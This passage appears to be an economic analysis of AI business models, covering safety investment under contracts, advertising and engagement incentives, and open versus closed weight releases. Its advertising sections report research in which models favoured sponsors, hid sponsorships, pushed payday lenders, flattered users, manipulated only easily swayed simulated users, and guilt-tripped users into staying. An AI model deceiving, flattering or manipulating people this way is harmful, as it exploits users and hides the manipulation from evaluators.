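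Anthropic's contracts are still very different from Tsoy's subscriptions. Serving the tokens it sold cost $2.4bn in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so its prices are far above the cost of inference. In June it had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to come, less than the $13.1bn that business customers had paid in usage fees over the previous six months.

### Competition between customers

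Competition leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. A customer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it chooses how much to invest. With ten customers, a *γ* of 0.9 and a *β* of 0.5, each customer's safety target is about four times the level that maximises their combined profit. It is also about 30% above the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from the products to that profit but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

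Tougher competition can also make customers less safe, because it reduces their profits and therefore how much they gain from cutting costs. With ten customers, the target falls by roughly half as their products become more alike, until *γ* reaches about 0.9. Beyond that, the incentive to take sales from rivals grows slightly faster than profits shrink, and the target begins to rise.

Having more customers gives the supplier more reason to invest in safety training, because it can sell the benefit of the same training to each of them. Under subscriptions with a *ρ* of 0.5, doubling the number of customers quadruples the supplier's investment, provided the customers still add training of their own. The customers' target falls at the same time. With enough customers, the supplier does all the safety training, and any further customers then increase everyone's protection.

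### Standards, fines and liability

A regulator could set a minimum level of protection for the customers' finished products. In Tsoy's model, a minimum above the customers' target makes those products safer without reducing the supplier's investment, and a minimum below it has no effect. If the minimum is too high, customers may stop using AI.

Setting a minimum for the supplier does not always raise protection. In the example with a target of 100, requiring the supplier to collect 2,500 examples would leave protection unchanged, because customers would cut their own training to match. Under subscriptions, it would still reduce the total cost from $812 to $750, though the supplier's extra fees would no longer quite cover its extra training. To raise protection above 100, the regulator would have to require more than 10,000 examples, and a supplier facing a very strict rule might leave the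 market.

Fines for accidents raise *b*. If a fine doubles *b* and *β* is 0.5, the customers' target rises by 59%. But the supplier does no extra training as long as customers are adding their own, because its work is worth what it saves them on training, and the price of that training hasn't changed. A subsidy for the supplier could help with the collective-action problem, and Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

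Gertz and Kilcrease's proposal to clarify who is liable may achieve less than it seems. Tsoy finds that if the law only moves part of an existing liability from customers to the supplier, safety and profits stay the same because the supplier raises its fees to cover it. Adding new liability can increase safety, but only if training prevents most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the whole business smaller and safety work less rewarding.

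### How a weak standard can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a more worrying conclusion about minimum standards. In its model, a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's technology can each invest in performance and safety, and they share the revenue. In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and investing *x* costs *x*². Without regulation, each invests 0.25 in safety, for a total of 0.5.

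Suppose a regulator now requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5, and holds only the specialist responsible. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference before it can sell anything. The product's safety falls to 0.4. The developer's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no standard.

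Laufer and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in performance and safety even without regulation. Standards that bind both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from safety rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest this much without the standards, but neither could trust the other to do so.

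Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to the quadratic costs and to Laufer and colleagues not directly modelling competition or bargaining. Bargaining alone can't explain the difference, because Laufer and colleagues found that weak standards still backfired when the companies negotiated their shares of the revenue. The timing of the negotiation probably matters more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies negotiate before anyone invests, so a developer that then neglects safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates after its training and gets a lower fee if it has done less training.

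The effect of a weak standard also depends on the shape of the costs. In Tsoy's model, customers pay the same for every example and always train up to their target, so a standard below that target makes no difference. In the other model, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, unless a regulator forces it to add more, so a weak standard gives the developer a guarantee it didn't have before.

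The timing of Anthropic's current contracts looks more like that in Tsoy's model. Kahn reports that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so a disappointing new AI model could quickly cost it revenue. Multi-year contracts would weaken this pressure by fixing some terms before Anthropic trains its later models. They could therefore reduce its incentive to invest in safety, even though the minimum spend has the opposite effect.

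### What the model leaves out

Tsoy covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophes. The supplier has no incentive to reduce externalities, such as the harm to victims of non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Counting harm to consumers would not always justify more safety training, though. In an extension of the model, Tsoy shows that safer AI lowers customers' costs and leads them to produce more, which can cause more of the accidents that training doesn't prevent.

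Customers in the economic model also know how much safety training the supplier has done before they bargain. If they couldn't tell, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, the supplier couldn't charge more for a safer AI model and would have no incentive to invest in safety under either kind of contract. This assumption is probably the hardest to defend, because business buyers can learn little from developers' model cards.

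The main results assume identical customers, though Tsoy finds similar behaviour when their costs differ. They also assume that AI changes costs too little to drive any customer out of business. Because this change in costs is assumed to be small, the fee comparison ignores how token fees affect customers' use of the model. Less use would mean fewer accidents, which could offset some of the lost protection.

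The model has only one supplier, so it can't cover races between developers. Tsoy sketches a version with several suppliers, in which competition lowers fees but doesn't change how much safety training each supplier does. This result depends on customers finding it hard to switch suppliers. If switching were easy, suppliers would compete until they earned nothing from serving customers.

Token fees may also let a supplier charge for more tokens than it used, because customers can't see how the supplier produces an answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a trusted auditor check for this, using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

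Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues test their predictions on data from real companies. Anthropic's change of contracts might provide a test, but that test would require figures on both Anthropic's safety work and its customers'. If Anthropic's safety budget grew while its customers' safety budgets shrank, the customers' products might be no safer than before.

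## Advertising and engagement as sources of income

Tsoy's supplier can charge more for a safer model because its customers are businesses that lose money when accidents happen. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so OpenAI has to earn money from them another way, and it has sold advertising since February 2026. Critics argue that advertising makes models less safe. Advertising income grows with the number of users and the time they spend, and a developer can increase both by training its model to flatter people or make them reluctant to leave. It can also charge advertisers more if the model persuades people to buy. The developer would lose income by removing these behaviors, so it has less reason to remove them than a developer without advertising.

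The argument applies only to some kinds of safety. Advertising gives a developer no reason to neglect the security of its model weights. It can also give the developer a reason to invest in certain safeguards, because advertisers don't want their names beside disturbing conversations. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a tool that lets some advertisers exclude phrases, and planned pilots with outside firms that judge whether conversations suit a brand.

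The profit from longer use also depends on the cost of inference. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for *t* hours a year, and each hour costs the developer *c* in inference. If the user pays a subscription of *p* a year, the developer earns *p* − *ct*, so each extra hour reduces its profit. If the user instead sees advertisements worth *a* per hour, the developer earns (*a* − *c*)*t*, so extra hours increase its profit only if *a* is larger than *c*.

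### Who sells advertising

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads. Adults on the free plan or Go, the cheapest subscription, see ads. The ads are labeled, appear apart from the answer and, according to OpenAI, don't influence it. None appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to children. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

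By October, OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized ad revenue was $1bn in August, $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, warned that the $3bn figure scales up revenue from a single peak day, InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) reports.

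Even $3bn a year in advertising revenue is only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a subscriber to the $20 Plus plan pays $240 a year. The GPT-5 estimates imply that serving free users cost OpenAI $5–6bn a year in late 2025. If the cost is still similar, advertising covers about half of it, and an average hour of free use loses money. OpenAI then has more reason to sell subscriptions, or to attract people who are shopping, than to prolong conversations in general. A lonely user's long conversation about depression, for example, would cost it money and earn nothing, because its rules prohibit ads near that topic. But OpenAI is aiming for $100bn a year from ads by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Meta sells AI subscriptions*. At that level, $83 a year for each current user, longer conversations would probably earn more than they cost.

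AI developers differ in how they use advertising and subscriptions. The Next Web reports that xAI is building Grok into the advertising business of X, its sister social network. Meta, which depends on advertising, began selling subscriptions to its chatbot in May 2026 for $7.99 and $19.99 a month. In early 2026, Google was showing ads in its AI search summaries but not in its Gemini assistant, according to Search Engine Journal. As these companies' sources of income converge, it becomes harder to compare developers funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions.

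Anthropic has promised that Claude won't show ads, let advertisers influence its answers, or include product placements users didn't ask for (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that the promise won't last, since OpenAI's Sam Altman also changed his mind about ads. The promise costs Anthropic little for now, because the company earns mostly from usage fees and has been short of chips to serve even its paying customers.

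### Biased recommendations

The most direct danger is that a chatbot recommends what its sponsors sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

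| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

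In an experiment with sponsored books, moving the ads from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference to sales. Having the chatbot try to persuade users to buy the books more than doubled their sales, and labels did little to protect users. OpenAI's rule that ads stay out of answers is therefore a much stronger protection than its rule that ads be labeled. Keeping ads out of answers is also expensive, because a model that promoted sponsors' products could sell far more of them.

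The harm in the experiment was small, though a bad choice of loan or insurance policy would cost people more. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

Models can also favour sponsors without being required to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company sponsored by some airlines, with instructions that encouraged them to favour the sponsors but left the choice to them. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude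 4.5 Opus 28%. But when Claude brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked for, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Users can therefore protect themselves easily if they know they need to, though the table is less help to someone who doesn't know what to compare. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

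These experiments measured how models behave when they are told about sponsors, and OpenAI promises not to tell its models about them. An audit of real ads in ChatGPT supports the promise so far. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. They found the ads clearly separated from the answers, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods also saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income reduced the odds of an ad by about 2%, which compounds to around 60% over a difference of $50,000. The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI, its advertisers or the content of the conversations caused this.

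The separation is already becoming less simple. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, but the chatbot with labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment was just as open about its purpose and still persuaded most people.

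Older platforms suggest how the rules might erode. Google's founders wrote in their original paper on the search engine that advertising would bias search engines against consumers (Contrary Research, *Artificial Influence*), and then built the largest advertising business in the world. Research described in O'Reilly (2024), *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, found that the sponsored products shoppers clicked most in Amazon's search results were 17% more expensive, on average, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputes the research, saying it overstates limited data.

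### Training for engagement

A developer that keeps advertising out of its answers can still train its model to keep people using it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to increase engagement at Chai, a company that runs a chatbot app. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to filter out the chatbot's less engaging replies. In randomised tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. The researchers didn't measure whether those users were better or worse off.

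Flattery is one way to bring users back to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often. It also reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering one became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that trains on users' ratings will tend to produce flattery without intending to.

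Average ratings can hide the manipulation of a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer that tested such a model on typical users would not see the manipulation.

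Cruder ways of keeping users engaged can backfire. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In roughly two-fifths of cases, the chatbot tried to stop them with guilt, hints of something interesting to come, or similar tactics. In experiments, these tactics led people to chat up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. They also made people more likely to say that they would quit the app. One app, Flourish, never used these tactics, so it is possible to build a companion app without them.

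### The flattering model of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and applauding people who had stopped taking their medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

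ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so advertising can't be the whole cause. Plans for ads could have contributed, since Friar had told the Financial Times in December 2024 that OpenAI was considering them. But subscriptions alone would have been enough. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months. Reducing cancellations to 4% extends that to 25 months, which brings in another $100 from someone who pays $20 a month. A developer that sells subscriptions would prefer people to stay for years and rarely use the model, but it still gains if they are too attached to the model to cancel.

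The New York Times reported in November 2025 that a flattering version of ChatGPT had done well in trials partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. It also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Paying customers also wanted the warmer GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days.

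Subscriptions reward developers for whatever people will keep paying for, which includes comfort and habit as well as usefulness. This is a problem for a Japan Times column's view that subscriptions lead developers to make their products as useful as possible. Advertising would also reward developers for each extra hour people spent using a product, once the ads earned more than the hour cost to provide. OpenAI may be moving towards that point, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that it wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of attracting more users.

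### Personal data

Advertising also rewards a developer for learning about its users. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) points out that models can infer much more from routine questions. Deleting old conversations would make a developer's ads less relevant and therefore less valuable.

Meta uses conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads people see on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta says it excludes topics such as health, politics and sexual orientation, but *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that how it will exclude them remains unclear. OpenAI chooses ads using the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, though users can turn personalisation off. OpenAI gives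 advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks.

OpenAI's promise limits only the data that leaves the company, so it can still gather more about its users. Advertisers can send it data on the purchases that follow an ad, which adds spending habits to the information it already has from ChatGPT conversations. Subscriptions also give developers some incentive to collect data, because a chatbot that remembers its user is more useful and harder to replace. But a subscriber can benefit from that memory directly, while much of an advertising profile is useful only to sellers.

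### Free access and separation

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) defends advertising as a way to pay for free access, saying that ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Forrester found that only 6% of consumers would move to a paid plan because of ads. Without ad income, OpenAI would have to subsidise free users from other revenue, give them fewer messages or serve them a weaker model. Seeing labelled ads may be a good trade for people who can't afford $20 a month for a paid plan.

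OpenAI also argues that it can keep advertising apart from the model. This is credible for recommendations, because outsiders can repeat the audit and catch the company if it breaks its word. It is much less convincing for engagement. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful, but in April 2025 its measure of helpfulness included ratings that rewarded flattery, without any advertiser interfering. The company's January 2026 advertising principles say that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but a target for the number of daily users could reward much the same behaviour. Outsiders can't check either promise without seeing which measures OpenAI uses in training and in deciding what to release.

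OpenAI introduced ads in the US first and then in other countries in stages. If it serves the same model everywhere, comparing how flattering ChatGPT became in countries with and without ads would show no effect even if advertising had influenced training, because any change to the model would reach all countries at once. Internal records of why OpenAI chose one version of a model over another would be better evidence of advertising's effect.

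### Character.AI and the courts

Courts could make manipulative design unprofitable even if users never demand anything better. The clearest case so far is Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after becoming deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. That November, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with several of the families.

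Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32m for its platform, about 3% of the $1bn at which investors had once valued it. Lawsuits over its engagement-driven design were only part of the company's trouble. It had also lost its founders and many of its researchers, it had to pay to run models for millions of people who paid nothing, and it had shut out many of its most devoted users, partly because of the lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

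Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is better evidence that liability works than its bankruptcy, because the company changed its product while it was still in business. The bankruptcy is a weaker deterrent to others because the founders and early investors had already made their money. Google had reportedly paid $2.7bn in August 2024 to license the company's technology and hire its founders, two months before Garcia sued. The platform will keep running under its new owner, which will also receive users' conversations, except those of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the sale of that data.

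Character.AI earned money from both advertising and subscriptions, which it sold for $9.99 a month. Both gave it a reason to make characters that people wanted to keep talking to, so advertising was not the main cause of its problems.

Lawsuits work best when the harm is severe and someone can trace it to a particular chatbot. A traveller who pays $700 too much for a sponsored flight may never find out, and wouldn't hire a lawyer over it if they did. Regulators can deal with losses like these more easily. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship could already break American rules on deceptive advertising. Flattery is harder to address through lawsuits or regulation, because a person who enjoys it has no obvious loss to report.

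## Open and closed releases as business strategies

OpenAI earns money from free ChatGPT users by showing them advertisements, but someone who downloads a model from Z.ai or Moonshot may never deal with the developer again. A cloud company can also download the same model and sell access to it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to earn its money back in other ways.

### What a developer gains by giving weights away

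One way to profit from a free model is to sell something that people need more of when models are cheap. Joel Spolsky, a software writer, argued in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that companies often give software away to increase demand for whatever they sell alongside it. Running a model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that rents out computers can gain from a free model.

Suppose a cloud company keeps its model closed and earns *m* on the model and *k* on the computing for each job customers run. If it publishes the weights, competition drives *m* to zero, but total use grows to *g* times its previous level, and the company hosts a share *c* of it. Publishing pays if *gc* is larger than 1 + *m*/*k*, using the values of *m* and *k* before publication. If *m* and *k* are equal, a company that hosts 40% of the use needs total use to grow more than fivefold. If a rival already gives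 away an equally good model, *m* is already close to zero, and the same company needs total use to grow only about two and a half times.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group behind the Qwen models, took in $7.1bn from AI cloud and computing services in the second quarter of 2026, according to 张. Paid access to its models was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.4bn a year, or about $600m a quarter, so a 9% rise in cloud sales would add as much revenue as all the paid access. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, credits open models with increasing demand for its cloud, though an AI boom would have increased that demand anyway.

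Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models for a similar reason, and hardly needs to care who hosts them, because most hosts buy its chips. Amazon, which rents out computers on a larger scale than Alibaba, released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon also resells Claude, and a cheap model of its own may help it bargain with Anthropic.

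Meta had no cloud business to promote when it published its Llama models. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta had already saved billions by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Zuckerberg hoped outsiders would improve Llama in the same way. If Meta spent $10bn a year on running its models and outsiders found a way to cut that by 10%, Meta would save $1bn.

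Other developers give the model away and sell help running it. Mistral, based in Paris, installs models for European companies and governments that want to keep their data on machines they control. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Customers could install such a model themselves, but many don't have the engineers to do it. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue from this kind of work, at a better margin than it made on API access. But each new customer needed its own installation and maintenance, and Z.ai told shareholders that these costs limited its ability to grow.

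A free model can also attract users for a product the developer later sells. Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026 but said smaller Qwen4 models would soon be available, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). An engineer who has built a product on a small Qwen model can switch to the large one with little extra work.

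Governments may reward open release too. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) describes AI+, a programme of China's State Council to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration. Free models make that cheaper, and developers have a reason to help the programme because state funds invest heavily in Chinese AI. The American government encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models.

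### How Chinese developers earn money

In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026), Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that China's six leading developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax) together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance has the highest annualized revenue from AI, at about $4bn, followed by Alibaba at $2.4bn and Moonshot at about $1bn. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover model access and leave out much of what they earn from AI elsewhere in their businesses.

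Wu and Ho identify five sources of income. The examples and margins below come from 张's summary of their work.

| Source of income | Example | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | MiniMax's video and companion apps | 4.7% (Jan–Sept 2025) |
| Paid access to models | Z.ai's API | 18.9% (2025), 24.6% (Jan–June 2026) |
| Paid access to models | DeepSeek's API for its V4 models | 70–80% |
| Systems for businesses and governments | Z.ai's private installations | 48.8% (2025) |
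| Licence fees | Moonshot's terms for companies that host Kimi K3 | Not disclosed |
| Indirect income | Alibaba's cloud, ByteDance's advertising | Not disclosed |

ByteDance's advertising shows how large the indirect income can be. Its video model, Seedance, has made short dramas much cheaper to produce. Studios released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025, and almost all used AI. To find an audience, the studios advertise on ByteDance's video app, Douyin, and their spending peaked at about 120m yuan ($18m) a day.

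Developers without a cloud or an advertising business have more trouble making money from open releases. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models and hosts. Twelve other companies were selling access to the model a day later and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai's. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but the number of tokens Z.ai sold still fell by about 70%.

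Outside companies also handled about 75% of calls to GLM-5 on OpenRouter, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026), and only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. This helps explain why Chinese models are so widely used but earn so little. In one week of September 2026, they processed 61.2tn tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 21.8tn for American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's figures overstate their popularity, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly to customers directly. Low prices also help explain the gap between use and revenue. Most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04–0.50, while the most expensive version of Claude costs $2–4, according to Rhodium Group research reported by Huxiu.

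Rhodium found that cloud companies hosting Chinese open models usually pay the models' developers nothing. Moonshot is trying to change that with the licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. The licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20m to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Reuters reported that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. At 30%, Moonshot would keep $30 of every $100 in sales without running the model itself, whereas Z.ai keeps about $25 of every $100 it sells through its own API.

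Companies that use K3 only internally don't have to pay. Moonshot may also struggle to enforce these terms, because American copyright law generally protects only what humans create, and an automated process produces a model's weights. But Z.ai has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud companies, and Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its service in October on such terms, so some hosts will pay for a good relationship with the developer. Moonshot also gives itself a short head start by selling access to its models before it publishes their weights. The gap was 11 days for K3 and 12 days for its successor, K3.1 Pro.

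### Does the revenue model explain the choice?

Meta changed its release policy without changing its main source of income. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued for openness. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, the company released its best model, Muse Spark, without its weights. Meta earned nearly all its revenue from advertising in both 2024 and 2026.

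Meta's position behind the leaders can't explain the change either, since it was closer to them when it published its best models. The benefits of publishing may have shrunk. Many Chinese developers first built on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and later released stronger open models of their own. Outsiders then had less reason to spend time improving Llama, while Meta was spending far more on researchers and chips.

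Alibaba's policy has changed more than once. It kept two flagships closed in 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*), but three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba was a cloud company throughout, and a cloud company can have reasons for either choice. Everyone who uses a closed model must use it on Alibaba's computers, while an open model may attract more users, but some of them will run it with other hosts.

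Qwen4-Max wasn't clearly ahead of the free alternatives, either. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Closing the model also didn't let Alibaba charge more for it. Access costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. Disagreement inside the company may have contributed to the decision to close the model. In *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, aiproem relays hearsay that Alibaba's chief executive and the former head of Qwen fell out over open release and making money.

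By contrast, Z.ai's revenue model changed almost completely in 2026 because it moved away from private installations. The company kept publishing its models even though other hosts were now taking its sales.

So a developer's revenue model doesn't determine its release policy. Whether the developer is behind its competitors explains the policy better, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed and publish, at most, weaker ones. A company with the best model can charge a high price for it, so *m* is large and publishing is expensive. A company whose customers could switch to a free equivalent gives up little by publishing. The amount given up depends on a model's lead over the best open model, not on how far it trails the best closed one. The revenue model still matters, because it determines how much the company earns from hosting, advertising or support once the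 model is free.

Trailing the leaders doesn't by itself make a company publish its models. ByteDance faces the same American chip restrictions as its Chinese rivals, but in 2025 it kept its strongest models closed and published only a smaller one. It could reach users without giving models away because its chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and its cloud handled nearly half of the tokens processed on China's public clouds that year.

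Chinese developers have other reasons to publish their models. Fortune (2026) describes open release as a response to tighter capital, fewer advanced chips and smaller profits at home. Foreign customers who won't send data to China can also run an open model themselves. Epoch AI found that MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue abroad and Z.ai only 9.8%, so this matters more to MiniMax, yet both publish. The chip shortage may matter more than foreign customers. In *Part II*, aiproem points to scarce computing power as a limit on what Chinese developers can earn from selling access. A developer that can't serve any more customers loses few sales when another company hosts its model. DeepSeek, for instance, uses more than 70% of its computing power for training. If the shortage explains why Chinese developers publish, they should start to close their models as they get more chips.

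A developer's beliefs may also influence whether it releases its models openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. That view was easier to hold while a hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek's research.

### Building on open models and copying closed ones

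Open weights let a company start from a strong model instead of paying to train its own. Chinese developers did this with Llama, and American companies now do it with Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company using open weights can also adapt the model to its own work and keep using the same version for as long as it likes, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

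The developer of the original model gets little of the value this creates. If it earns less, it can afford less research. Closed developers also earn less once a free model is good enough to replace theirs. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, calls Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the first open model to compete seriously with Claude Opus and GPT at agentic work, for 15–20% of the price. Alderson guesses that computing costs are only about 10% of the $25 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge per million tokens. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, the share is about 15%.

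On Alderson's figures, a closed developer makes a gross profit of $22.50 per million tokens. If it cut its price to $5 to match an open model, its gross profit would fall to $2.50 per million tokens, a 50% margin, and it would have to sell nine times as many tokens to make the same total.

How much this matters depends on how soon the open model arrives. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. At full profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to repay the cost of four months of research. If an open equivalent had appeared after four months and halved that profit, repayment would have taken about 16 months. A developer that expects this has less reason to fund expensive exploratory research, unless it can profit in ways that are harder to copy, such as using its models for its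 own research.

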